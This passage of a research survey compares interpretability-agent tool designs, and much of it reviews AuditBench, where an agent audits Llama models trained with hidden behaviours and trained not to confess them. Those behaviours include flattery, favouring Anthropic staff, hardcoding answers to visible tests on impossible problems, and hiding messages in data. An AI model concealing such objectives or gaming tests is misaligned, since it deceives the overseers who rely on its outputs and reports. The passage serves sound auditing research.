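Datalayer's *Jupyter MCP Server* keeps long computations running after the agent's session ends, which would suit a sweep over a large model. Glama's *notebook-tools-mcp* describes a server that reads and edits notebook files without running them. Its developers estimate that an agent wastes about 294,000 tokens when it opens a 1 MB notebook as an ordinary file, because most of the file is encoded images. An agent therefore needs a tool that extracts the relevant cells, although a saved notebook is a good record for people.

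### Small servers with fixed calls

NeuronScope's four MCP tools cover a narrow set of experiments on one prompt at a time.

| Tool | Reply |
|---|---|
| `trace` | The predicted token, the heads with the largest direct attribution, and the most active MLP neurons |
| `activations` | Averages, ranges and peak positions for activations at every layer |
| `patch` | The prediction and its score before and after zeroing one component of a layer |
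| `circuit` | The drop in score after ablating each of the top candidates separately |

Every reply is a JSON document with a version number and the name of the operation. The `circuit` reply also has a field saying that the method is approximate and misses interactions between components. The agent gets a structured error when a call fails, for example because the prompt is too long. A recent version rejects models with more than two billion parameters by default, but it sets no time limit.

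At the other extreme, *chuk-mcp-lazarus*, by chrishayuk, offers 64 tools. `head_attribution` ranks heads much as `trace` does, and `component_intervention` can zero a single head. Other tools train probes, compare two models, or swap activations between prompts. The server can run many experiments that NeuronScope cannot, but the agent has to choose among 64 tool descriptions. Glama also lists a server with eight tools for probe and SAE experiments on Google Colab.

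These are early projects, and none reports how well an agent performs with its tools. NeuronScope's documentation listed one GitHub star in August 2026. chrishayuk provides 53 automated tests and some scripted demonstrations, which check that the tools run. Glama gives all four NeuronScope tools an A for how clearly their descriptions are written.

### What interpretability studies show

No published study appears to have given an interpretability agent the same task with fixed calls and with code. Khan and colleagues come closest by comparing HYVE with Claude Code, but the two agents used different workflows and both wrote code. The results are still relevant to two of the arguments.

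Fixed calls are harder to misuse than code. GPT-5.4's experiment plans got the highest ratings, but nearly half of its code calls failed, and it left more hypotheses unresolved than Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The failures are well documented and include wrong tensor shapes, misused library functions and positions shifted by the start token. Human raters scored the plans from 0 to 2 on whether each experiment would really test its hypothesis, and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, compared with 1.24 for Sonnet 4.6. This ranking is uncertain because the ratings cover only 17 components and the raters often disagreed.

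A fixed patching call would prevent many of these errors. Khan and colleagues suggest more constrained helper functions for the same reason, but did not test them. The surrounding workflow also affects how often calls succeed. On the same 31 circuits, 94% of Sonnet 4.6's code calls succeeded in HYVE, compared with 69% in Claude Code.

Khan and colleagues also describe an experiment that a fixed tool might well not have supported. HYVE, running on Sonnet 4.6, studied how Llama-3-8B adds three numbers. One head in layer 16 attended to the third number, so HYVE proposed that it was a main route for that number. Ablating the head did not reduce accuracy. HYVE then proposed that the head was a backup and ablated it together with two heads in layer 15. This reduced accuracy more than ablating only the two layer 15 heads, which supported the new explanation.

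NeuronScope's tools ablate one component at a time, so an agent that relied on them would probably have dismissed the head. A designer could add a call that accepts a list of heads, but would first have to realise that agents need it.

The evidence on readability is weaker. Two `patch` replies always measure the same thing, so a researcher can compare them quickly. Two agents that write their own code may both report an "ablation effect" but calculate it differently, and the researcher can find the difference only by reading the code. Goodfire says human checking is now the main limit on how many agent experiments it can use, which makes short, uniform records valuable. But nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to check a fixed tool's output or an agent's own code.

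### Borrowed evidence on cost and accuracy

The controlled comparisons in this part tested agents on tasks other than investigating neural networks, so the results are only indirect evidence about interpretability tools.

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) compared the designs on simulated business software with 42 tools for jobs such as billing, logs and calendars. With ordinary calls, the agent received every tool's schema and the full result of every call. In code mode, it searched for the functions it needed and wrote a script, and only the script's final output returned to the context window. Rai also tested both designs with a small model that chose a few relevant tools in advance. Each cell gives the share of 119 tasks the agent completed and the average tokens per task.

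| Agent | Ordinary calls | Calls, tools chosen in advance | Code | Code, tools chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86%, 26,602 | 82%, 15,099 | 99%, 4,362 | 98%, 5,703 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87%, 16,779 | 87%, 10,439 | 89%, 5,112 | 93%, 3,921 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36%, 74,608 | 56%, 35,547 | 55%, 7,553 | 67%, 9,867 |

Code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary tool calls. Part of that saving comes from leaving out unused schemas, which a server with only four tools would not need to do. In the two columns where the tools were chosen in advance, which removes most of the difference in schemas, code still used 62% to 72% fewer tokens.

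The gains in accuracy are less certain because the 119 tasks come from only 21 templates. After allowing for this, Rai found that code had a clear advantage over ordinary calls with Qwen and Nemotron, on a score that combines success, tokens and time. The result for Gemma was inconclusive.

The advantage of code also depended on what the agent knew about the functions. Rai wrote a short hint describing the data each one returned. Without these hints, success in code mode fell from 89% to 66% for Gemma and from 55% to 16% for Nemotron, well below their results with ordinary calls. Qwen's success rate hardly changed. Wrong assumptions about the shape of the data also caused many of HYVE's errors, so documenting the shape of every returned tensor would be an easy way to improve an interpretability library. For example, the note for a function that returns logits could state the order of the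 dimensions and that position 0 is the start token.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 models on 309 items from a public benchmark of function calls. Eleven did at least as well with code as with structured calls, but average accuracy across all 14 was slightly lower with code (77.0%) than with structured calls (78.6%). The average fell because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20 to 27 points lower with code, where they often wrote line breaks incorrectly and their scripts failed to run. The other 11 models averaged 82.3% with code and 78.0% with structured calls.

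The functions in this benchmark only return the arguments they receive. In tasks that chained calls, the models worked out the intermediate values themselves. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can write a correct call, but an interpretability agent also has to use the result.

Patel and colleagues' results on large batches are more relevant to a sweep over heads. With structured calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made all the required calls on every task that needed up to 70 at once, on 75% of the tasks that needed 72, and on none that needed 100. With code, it completed every task that needed 72 or 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol could make all 100 with structured calls. An agent that tried to ablate GPT-2's 144 heads with separate calls in one turn could hit such a limit.

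Structured calls used fewer tokens than code until a task needed about 26 calls, because the instructions for code were longer. At 48 calls, structured calls used 5,097 tokens and code used 3,535. Fixed tools are therefore likely to use fewer tokens for a single `trace` request, and code is likely to use fewer for a sweep.

Patel and colleagues also cite Yang, Yu and Desell, who studied agents that write software. Restricting those agents to code execution changed their pass rates by less than three percentage points.

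Other studies show that well-designed structured calls can help. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gave software agents structured actions for reading and editing code, which lowered costs by 17% to 33% for three models and raised the share of problems they solved on the first attempt. Because the baseline agents also used tools, the study supports improving the design of calls but provides little evidence about whether they could replace a notebook.

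Structured formats can cause errors of their own. In *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots for analysing software, models filled in a JSON form that a program then translated. Two models with at least 70 billion parameters always produced a valid form, but Qwen 7B did so 65% of the time and Llama 8B 53%. An investigator agent running on a small model could have similar trouble with a complicated tool schema.

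The trade-off between the two designs may also change as models improve. *GeoJSON Agents* (2025) built both for analysing map data. With stronger models, the code-writing design used fewer tokens, while the function-calling design mainly became more accurate.

### Named functions inside a code session

A designer can combine the two by putting reliable functions inside a notebook. The company behind marimo, a Python notebook, first gave Claude direct access to Python. According to marimo's *notebooks as a tool for agents*, that was enough for one-off experiments, but routine operations such as creating a cell required too much knowledge of the software's internals. The company therefore kept Python and added a small set of stable functions.

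mlxterp's *Agentic Interpretability Guide* applies the idea to interpretability without an MCP server. The agent imports a library and calls `behavior_localization` with two prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. The function measures direct attribution, patches the MLPs and attention layers, and then examines individual heads. The agent can read a short summary, request the full results, or run only some of the steps. For longer investigations, it writes experiments in one file but must not change a second file that defines the model and the measurements. This stops it from improving a result by changing how it is measured. The guide reports no results from agents.

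*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* uses a similar arrangement. The agent's prompt lists ready-made workflows, the inputs each one requires and the files it produces. The feature finder saves its tables and figures to disk, so the agent can open only the ones it needs.

For the "Tokyo" task, such a library could provide one tested function that ablates any list of heads and returns the change in the model's scores. The agent would write the loop over heads, choose the combinations and print the top five. Using the function would prevent the agent from zeroing a token position by mistake, while still letting it test a backup head together with the heads it replaces.

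## How much a tool should return, and how much work it should do

A function that ablates a list of heads returns one number and leaves the agent to decide what to try next. Other tools do much more in a single call. Some write a hundred test prompts and run them all, and others read thousands of feature activations and return only a few. The argument for building such tools is that an agent with better evidence should reach better conclusions. It depends on four premises:

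1. The tool's output contains evidence of what the agent is looking for.
2. The agent calls the tool often enough, and with sensible inputs.
3. The agent can tell the evidence from everything else in the reply.
4. The agent turns the evidence into the right hypothesis.

All four premises have to hold in the same run. If each held independently in 80% of runs, the tool would lead to the right answer in 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of them. Sheshadri and colleagues found tools that met the first premise but not a later one, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap.

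### One agent with thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* varies the tools while keeping the agent and the target models the same. Its 56 targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

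The researchers trained four versions of the target for each behaviour. They instilled the behaviour with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations from which another model had removed the confessions, or KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid.

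The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and 12 of them give it something more. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 896 times, 16 times on each target.

| What the agent has | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
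| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and a plain version of one of these three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat with honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion has the target continue text without chat formatting. User sampling has the target write the user's next message. Prefilling forces the target's answer to begin with words the agent chooses. The scaffolded versions use a second model to write many inputs at once.

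The five white-box tools are honesty steering, a second kind of steering, SAE features, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an earlier layer to see which tokens the model would predict from there. The tools' average result depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average of the five white-box tools |
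|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone |
| Conversations | SFT | About 34%, much the same as chat alone |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points below chat alone |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points below chat alone |

Each row has the same number of runs, so across all targets the white-box average is within half a point of chat alone. Honesty steering lowers that average because it scored 13 points below chat, so the other four must have averaged about 3 points above chat. Most of the benefit came from activation oracles and the second kind of steering, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

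In the KTO rows, the white-box tools lost their advantage. This is surprising because the training against confession acts on what the model writes in conversation, so one would expect it to hurt chat more than tools that read activations.

These figures come from the latest version of the paper. In their March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues gave about 37% for chat alone. They later reported that an average of 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The affected models sometimes invented a user's reply and carried on the conversation alone. The researchers corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated all the experiments, which probably explains the difference.

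### Testing a tool's output without an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools with static tests because running the full agent for every design choice would have cost too much. In these tests, they ran a tool on fixed inputs and judged the output directly. For text completion, they had the target model generate 50 continuations of the single word "Dear".

In the single-turn test, Haiku 4.5 reads all the outputs in one prompt and makes ten predictions, which a judge scores the same way as the agent's. In the strong-evidence test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows the true behaviour, reads each output separately and decides whether it would help an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour to find it. The tool passes on a target if at least 10% of its outputs would help.

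The researchers set the strength of each steering vector, and the filters on the SAE and logit-lens reports, using the share of outputs that qualified as strong evidence. This share is a reasonable test of the first premise but provides little evidence about the third. With 50 outputs, a tool passes if five are useful, even if the other 45 point to behaviours the target does not have. The judge also has an easier task than the agent, because it is told which clue to look for.

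A static test could cover some of this if it also counted false leads. One way would be to run the same tool on the original Llama model. If the judge finds as much "evidence" of a hidden behaviour there, the output reflects the tool or the prompts.

The choice of test models also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools on 12 targets, which covered six behaviours and both sources of training data but only SFT training against confession. They included no KTO-trained models, the targets on which the white-box tools did worse than chat. A threshold that suits one kind of target may remove the useful output on another. They did not report tuning the tools separately for KTO models, so it is unclear how much of the poorer performance is due to the choice of tuning targets.

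### Why scaffolded tools did better

The plain sampling tools failed mainly on the second premise. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. Agents that could prefill the target's response often started it with words the target would probably have written anyway, which reveals nothing new. Sheshadri and colleagues say in the blog post that agents often called a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat.

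The scaffolded version of text completion, `multisample_completions`, uses the same affordance as the plain version but requires much less of the agent, which only has to choose a batch size and can add a hint. Agents with this tool reliably uncovered some behaviours in the document-trained targets that agents with the plain version found in only about 15% of runs.

Scaffolding changes several things at once, so the difference may not come from packaging. The most obvious change is in the number of samples. One large call returns 100 responses of up to 128 tokens each, or up to 12,800 tokens of the target's text. None of this counts towards the agent's budget of 25,000 tokens, whereas the agent would use 3,000 of those tokens to write 100 inputs of 30 tokens each.

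The second model's instructions also include techniques the researchers already knew to be effective. For text completion, the instructions suggest openings such as "INTERNAL MEMO:" and sentences that break off just before a sensitive point. For prefilling, they suggest a fake private scratchpad. An agent with the plain tool may have had to come up with these techniques itself.

Haiku 4.5 wrote better inputs, or at least more of them, when writing them was its only task. Both models are Haiku 4.5, so a more capable writer doesn't explain the difference.

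To separate these causes, researchers could let the plain tool accept a list of inputs, so the agent could submit 100 of its own. They could also limit every configuration to the same number of responses from the target. *AuditBench* includes neither comparison. Its results support giving an agent a scaffolded tool but do not show which part of the scaffold to keep.

The size of the gain also depends on the target. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained targets with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Since its overall average was 58.0%, its average on conversation-trained targets must have been about

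(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%

The tool prompts a model to continue a document, and half of these models had learned their behaviour from documents. The tool may therefore work partly by making the model reproduce its training data. If a behaviour emerged some other way, there might be no such documents to reproduce.

No tool clearly improved on chat alone for the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and with KTO. Nine of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and the best scored only 2.1 points above it. That is about five extra successes in 224 runs, which could easily be chance.

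### When a reply misleads the agent

More tool output can leave an agent worse off than having no tool. In one configuration, the researchers ran in advance Petri, an automated auditor that acts out scenarios with the target. They ranked its conversations by how concerning or bizarre they were and offered the agent summaries of the top 50.

The summaries helped with some behaviours but not with others. In 41 of 64 runs, agents with summaries found the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 runs for agents with chat alone. But they found the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Agents with summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. The summaries partly replaced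 the agents' own search, and most of Petri's default scenarios concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with the 14 behaviours.

Honesty steering did more damage. The steering tool replaces the ordinary chat call, so every question the agent asks returns a steered answer alongside the normal one. The agent cannot turn the steered answers off, whereas it can ignore a list of SAE features after looking at it once.

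That alone does not explain the low score, because the second kind of steering uses the same call and the same reply, yet it was one of the two strongest white-box tools. The two kinds differ only in the vector and its strength. The second vector comes from examples in which the researchers used a prefill to draw out a confession.

The honesty vector is the difference between a single pair of answers. In the prompt, an assistant is instructed to play down parents' worries about their children, and a user asks whether it was designed to dismiss serious concerns. The assistant admits this in one answer and denies it in the other. The vector therefore captures admitting to a harmful purpose as well as honesty, and the steered targets often confessed to misalignment they did not have. Agents noticed that the steered answers differed from the normal ones and investigated. The strong-evidence test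 would not have caught the problem, because false confessions don't affect its result as long as enough outputs point to the real behaviour.

### What the SAE tool keeps and discards

The SAE tool takes the opposite approach to Petri and removes most of its output before the agent sees any. The fixed report outlined earlier takes four steps to build:

1. A program runs the target on 50 fixed prompts and records its activations at layer 50.
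2. An SAE from Goodfire finds the 50 strongest features at each token, and the program looks up their labels.
3. Haiku 4.5 removes features that concern punctuation, formatting, single words or the general behaviour of an assistant.
4. Haiku 4.5 scores the remaining features at each token from 0 to 1 for how well they fit one specific theme, and the program discards tokens that score below 0.4.

Some filtering is unavoidable, since step 2 would produce 50 × 40 × 50 = 100,000 labels if the prompts averaged 40 tokens. The researchers tried 11 thresholds for step 4 and chose 0.4 because lower values let in too much noise and higher ones removed too many tokens.

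However, each step can remove the evidence. The fixed prompts are questions that invite a confession, such as "What are you not allowed to say?" None of them mentions Russian foreign policy or unsolvable programming problems, so a behaviour that needs such a trigger may not affect the activations at all. Step 2 ranks features by raw strength, which favours those that fire on almost any text. Step 4 favours tokens where many features agree, so it can discard one relevant feature among many unrelated ones.

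Step 4 also tells Haiku 4.5 to reject features about AI systems and model identity. This makes sense because these prompts would activate such features in any chat model. But the hidden behaviours include subtle self-promotion and hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data, and the filter could discard the features the agent needs to detect either one.

The reply contains no matching list from the original Llama model, so an agent that sees a group of features about government cannot tell whether they are unusual for this target. A tool could remove the features that fire in both models before it applies any other filter. This would require access to the original model, which an auditor may not have.

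Like the SAE tool, the logit-lens and oracle tools take no arguments, so the results for all three apply to fixed reports on generic prompts, not to interactive lookups like those of Parkhamchuk and Payne or Tan and colleagues.

### From a clue to the right hypothesis

One target criticises proposals to regulate AI when a user brings up specific legislation. On the document-trained version with SFT, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE tool. The tool's report included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. Agents then asked the target about AI policy until its bias became clear.

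This is the strongest published case for the SAE tool, but it should be read with some caution. The target was one of the 12 the researchers had used to tune the tools, and they picked the example from 672 tool-target pairings. Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles led to the answer in 14 of 16 runs, while scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each did so in 15.

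When a problem is impossible, the second target model writes a program that only returns the expected answers to the test cases, and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE report on this model included a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This was the right subject, but agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

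The difference probably comes from what the agent has to do next. An obvious follow-up to a feature about AI regulation is to ask the model for its opinion of an AI law, and that question triggers the first behaviour. A feature about programming contests suggests asking for a program, but to trigger the second behaviour, the agent would also have to think of giving the target an impossible problem with visible tests. A label that names the subject is enough only if the obvious question about that subject triggers the behaviour.

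Scaffolded user sampling can show the agent what triggers a behaviour. When made to write a user's message, the model that favours Anthropic researchers often wrote as someone who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent could then pose as users from different companies and compare the answers. With SFT, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version. The agent rarely found the behaviour through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped.

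Agents can misinterpret even a plain description of a behaviour. One target becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

### Other targets, stronger agents and more output

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents become more capable, but they could not test this because all their runs used Haiku 4.5. Their ranking of the tools may also depend on how they trained the targets. Each target learned one behaviour from a concentrated set of data.

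*The Model Organism Lottery* examines this second problem with 61 models of about one billion parameters. The study used seven methods to train three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, into the models, and adjusted the training so that the versions showed each behaviour about equally often. White-box methods still gave very different results from one version to the next. The behaviours were often harder to detect when they were mixed into the model's original training data, and generally harder still in a second set of models trained on the first set's answers. SAEs produced so little valid signal that the main results leave them out. No agent chose tools in the study, but the results suggest that changing how a behaviour is trained into a model could raise or lower a white-box tool's score on *AuditBench*.

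*How to train your model organism* (2026) also finds that its measures of how realistic a target is correlate with how easily the target can be audited, but it does not show that one causes the other. Other groups can build new targets for such checks. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) repeats the two-stage training process for four of the behaviours.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested stronger agents on behaviours that nobody had planted and let them influence what the tools read. In one example, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain the function `randomNum(max, min)` and misstated its range in 26 of 30 answers. When an automated investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only one of 30. The model had apparently relied on the parameter names instead of following the arithmetic.

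The agent under test sees the original exchange and a description of such an edit. It must estimate the probability that the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It can read the target's activations but cannot change the prompt or steer the model, since doing either would amount to running the experiment.

The agent can call the SAE tool five times, each time picking up to 32 tokens and receiving labels for the 15 strongest features at each token. Karvonen and colleagues also tested activation oracles and a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary prose. None of the three helped Claude Opus 4.8 make better predictions than it made from reading the exchange alone. The overall result was the same for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for a second target model.

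The amount of output made no measurable difference either. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls from two to ten and the tokens per call from 16 to 64. For SAEs, this raised the maximum from 960 feature labels to 4,800. Across all tools and settings, AUROC differed from the no-tool baseline by −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, again without any gain.

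The replies changed some of the agents' answers for the better and others for the worse, so the agents were not simply ignoring them. The problem lay more in the content of the replies, which almost always mentioned both the subject of the edit and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Listing more subjects would not add that connection. For edits that did change the behaviour, the prose descriptions stated a cause only 0.6% of the time.

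This may also explain why such tools have done better on planted behaviours. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave concepts active that are unrelated to the prompt, and an agent can look for these. The cause of the `randomNum` mistake is in the prompt, so no unrelated concept stands out. The result is a reason for caution about using activation reports to explain ordinary behaviour, but it does not show that interactive lookup would fail on the planted behaviours in *AuditBench*.

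The two groups also disagree about which part of an investigation is hard. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that it is easy to check a hypothesis against evidence but difficult to find the right one among many. Karvonen and colleagues think a frontier model can usually guess the approximate cause of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 only a description of the behaviour from each of four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed researchers to a cause. In every case, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

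Four cases are a small sample, but the two positions are compatible because the agents start with different information. An agent in *AuditBench* has to find out what the behaviour is, so a reply that suggests an unexpected subject or trigger can save it a long search. An agent that has already seen the behaviour can probably list the likely causes itself, so it needs a tool that can rule some of them out, which a list of active features rarely does.

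## Letting the agent choose its experiments

To rule out an explanation, an agent needs an experiment whose result would differ if a rival explanation were true. An investigator agent can design one after seeing some results, but a one-shot baseline has only the results a program collected before anyone had a hypothesis.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the agent's choice of experiments matters. An automatic label said that one feature of Qwen3-4B detects English contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", but the feature fired only on "can't". If every text in a list of top activations contains "can't", the list fits both explanations, and reading it more carefully will not show which is right. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also reports that automatic explanations tend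 to be too broad.

But letting the agent choose its experiments does not always help. If an attention head attends to the previous word in all ten prompts a program has already run, an eleventh prompt adds little. The agent may also design a test badly or lose track of what it found. Parkhamchuk and Payne saw early findings get buried in runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens.

### Six published circuits

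Haklay and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of the two approaches, using six tasks for which researchers had already found a circuit and described what its parts do.

| Task | Target model | Components | Groups in the published account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete a range of years with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
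| Finish a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recall the colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recall which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

Both systems ran on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent had four tools: the logit lens, activation patching, a view of which tokens a head attends to, and a list of token positions. It started with logit-lens and attention results for ten prompts and had to request everything else. The baseline received results from all the tools on ten prompts, including activation patches from ten randomly chosen second prompts. It therefore also had causal evidence, but could not choose which prompts were used to produce it.

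The agent made 6,382 tool calls in all. Its accuracy was comparable to the baseline's, and neither system consistently matched the human accounts.

The judge, GPT-5, had only two to seven published descriptions to match each explanation with, so a rough explanation can be enough, and a more precise one does not score higher. For example, in the published account, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent tested this head with other verbs, with three people, and with companies instead of people. It concluded that the head works for human names but not for companies. If that is right, it adds to the published account, but it cannot raise the agent's score.

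The score may also fail to reflect the agent's mistakes. In the same run, the agent reported that the head encodes structure and not the identity of a name, although its logit-lens results showed the head strongly promoting one particular name. In one call, it also requested the attention at position 10 in three sentences of different lengths, so at least one of the queries probably missed the last word. The agent had a tool for checking positions. A baseline that reads ready-made results does not risk querying the wrong position.

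The tool descriptions may have made patching harder to interpret. The patching tool's example replaces "Italy" with "Germany", but the guidance below it explains what to conclude if the patch makes "Vienna" more likely. The answer for Germany would be "Berlin". Both systems received the descriptions, but only the agent had to use them to design its own patches. Haklay and colleagues did not test whether correcting the description would change the results.

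Some of the published descriptions are doubtful as well. One head in Pythia-160M is supposed to attend to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly reported this inconsistency could lose points for it.

Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads in the GPT-2 circuit for naming recipients, along with their roles, without running any experiments. It also guessed something close to the published account of the box task, though it didn't recognise the study. Both systems could therefore earn points without using the evidence, which would hide some of the benefit of choosing experiments.

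### Scores that do not need a published answer

Haklay and colleagues also tested how well each system grouped the heads, using a measure that does not depend on the human accounts. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers made two swaps for each pair, one of the weights that determine where a head attends and one of the weights that determine what it writes. They then calculated

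distance = ½ (√JSD_attend + √JSD_write)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the next-token probabilities moved after each swap. From these distances they computed a silhouette score, which is higher for more distinct groups. The table gives the average for each system, with the spread between runs.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
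| Recipient, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | −0.08 ± 0.13 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.00 ± 0.08 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.00 ± 0.10 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.05 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 ± 0.02 |

Both systems did better than random grouping, and neither was consistently ahead. The agent's largest lead, 0.11 on the GPT-2 recipient task, is smaller than the baseline's spread on that task. The clearest difference relative to the spread is on the box task, where the baseline did better. Even this difference is uncertain, because the fifteen groupings behind each average come from only three analyses of the components. The task with years is missing, presumably because the measure covers only heads and all the heads in that circuit belong to one group.

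These scores depend on both the experiments and a later grouping step. After the analysis, a separate call to Claude grouped the heads by their descriptions, without any further tests, so a good analysis could still score badly if the grouping was poor.

To find out whether the systems used the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. On the GPT-2 recipient task, they shuffled the values in each tool's results and returned a mixture:

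(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Accuracy barely changed up to an α of about 0.7 and then fell sharply for both systems. Memory alone therefore cannot explain their scores.

The agent may have tolerated noise below α = 0.7 without relying on memory, because the attention pattern could still be detected across prompts. In one prompt, the head in layer 9 gave 0.87 of its attention to the right name. At α = 0.7, the name keeps at least 0.3 × 0.87 ≈ 0.26, while some other token may receive 0.61 from the shuffled copy. If the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, that other token changes while the right name keeps its share, so ten prompts together could still reveal the pattern. The agent could also have run more prompts to average out the noise, but this did not protect it at high noise levels.

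### Gains in explaining SAE features

Agents fare better in studies of SAE features. Han and colleagues built SAGE, an agent in which GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. It tests each explanation by writing a text that should activate the feature and measuring the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries a different text. If it accepts several explanations, the final description can include all of them.

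The baseline was Neuronpedia's one-shot method, with the same ten texts and the same model, GPT-5. Han and colleagues tested ten features at each of four layers in three target models, 120 features in all. They used two scores:

- Generative accuracy: a model writes new sentences from the explanation. A sentence counts if the feature fires on it at more than half of its maximum on the original ten texts.
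- Predictive accuracy: a model uses the explanation to predict the activation of every token in texts held back for the test. The score is the correlation with the real activations.

These are the averages over the four layers.

| Target model | Generative, one-shot | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
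| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE's generative accuracy was 0.28 higher on average, but its predictive accuracy was only 0.07 higher. The generative test closely resembles SAGE's own loop, which writes a text from an explanation and checks that the feature fires. It also favours narrow explanations. If a feature responds to two unrelated words, an explanation that mentions only one can still get a perfect score, because every sentence written from it will contain a word that activates the feature. That explanation's predictive accuracy will be lower if the other word appears in the held-out texts, so the 0.07 gain is the better estimate of how much more complete the explanations became.

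When Han and colleagues raised the number of initial explanations from 5 to 15, predictive accuracy rose only from 0.648 to 0.667.

### A loop that refines and a loop that finds

*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), describes an agent with one loop for refining feature labels and another for discovering features. The refinement loop starts from a one-shot label. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar texts that should not, and runs them all through the target model. It scores the label on seven metrics. Some test whether a language model can use the label to recognise activating texts, and others measure how strongly the feature fires on the two sets. The agent identifies the metrics on which the label does worst, revises the label and repeats the process.

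In the discovery loop, the agent writes groups of prompts, for example in different languages, and a statistical program looks for features that separate them. A language model then screens the candidates and rejects most of them, keeping 18 of 2,453 for the Romance languages. The same program, applied to the neurons of a small transformer trained on Python code, recovered two of the four that researchers had identified by hand as responsible for closing quotation marks. This is useful evidence for the discovery method, but there was no comparison with a one-shot method, so it provides little evidence about the value of choosing experiments.

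Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared refinement with a one-shot baseline. The same model wrote one label from top-activating texts, which served as the baseline, and then refined it up to four times. They ranked all the labels by their average position on the seven metrics and counted how often each kind came first.

| Model | Features | One-shot label first | A refined label first |
|---|---|---|---|
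| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
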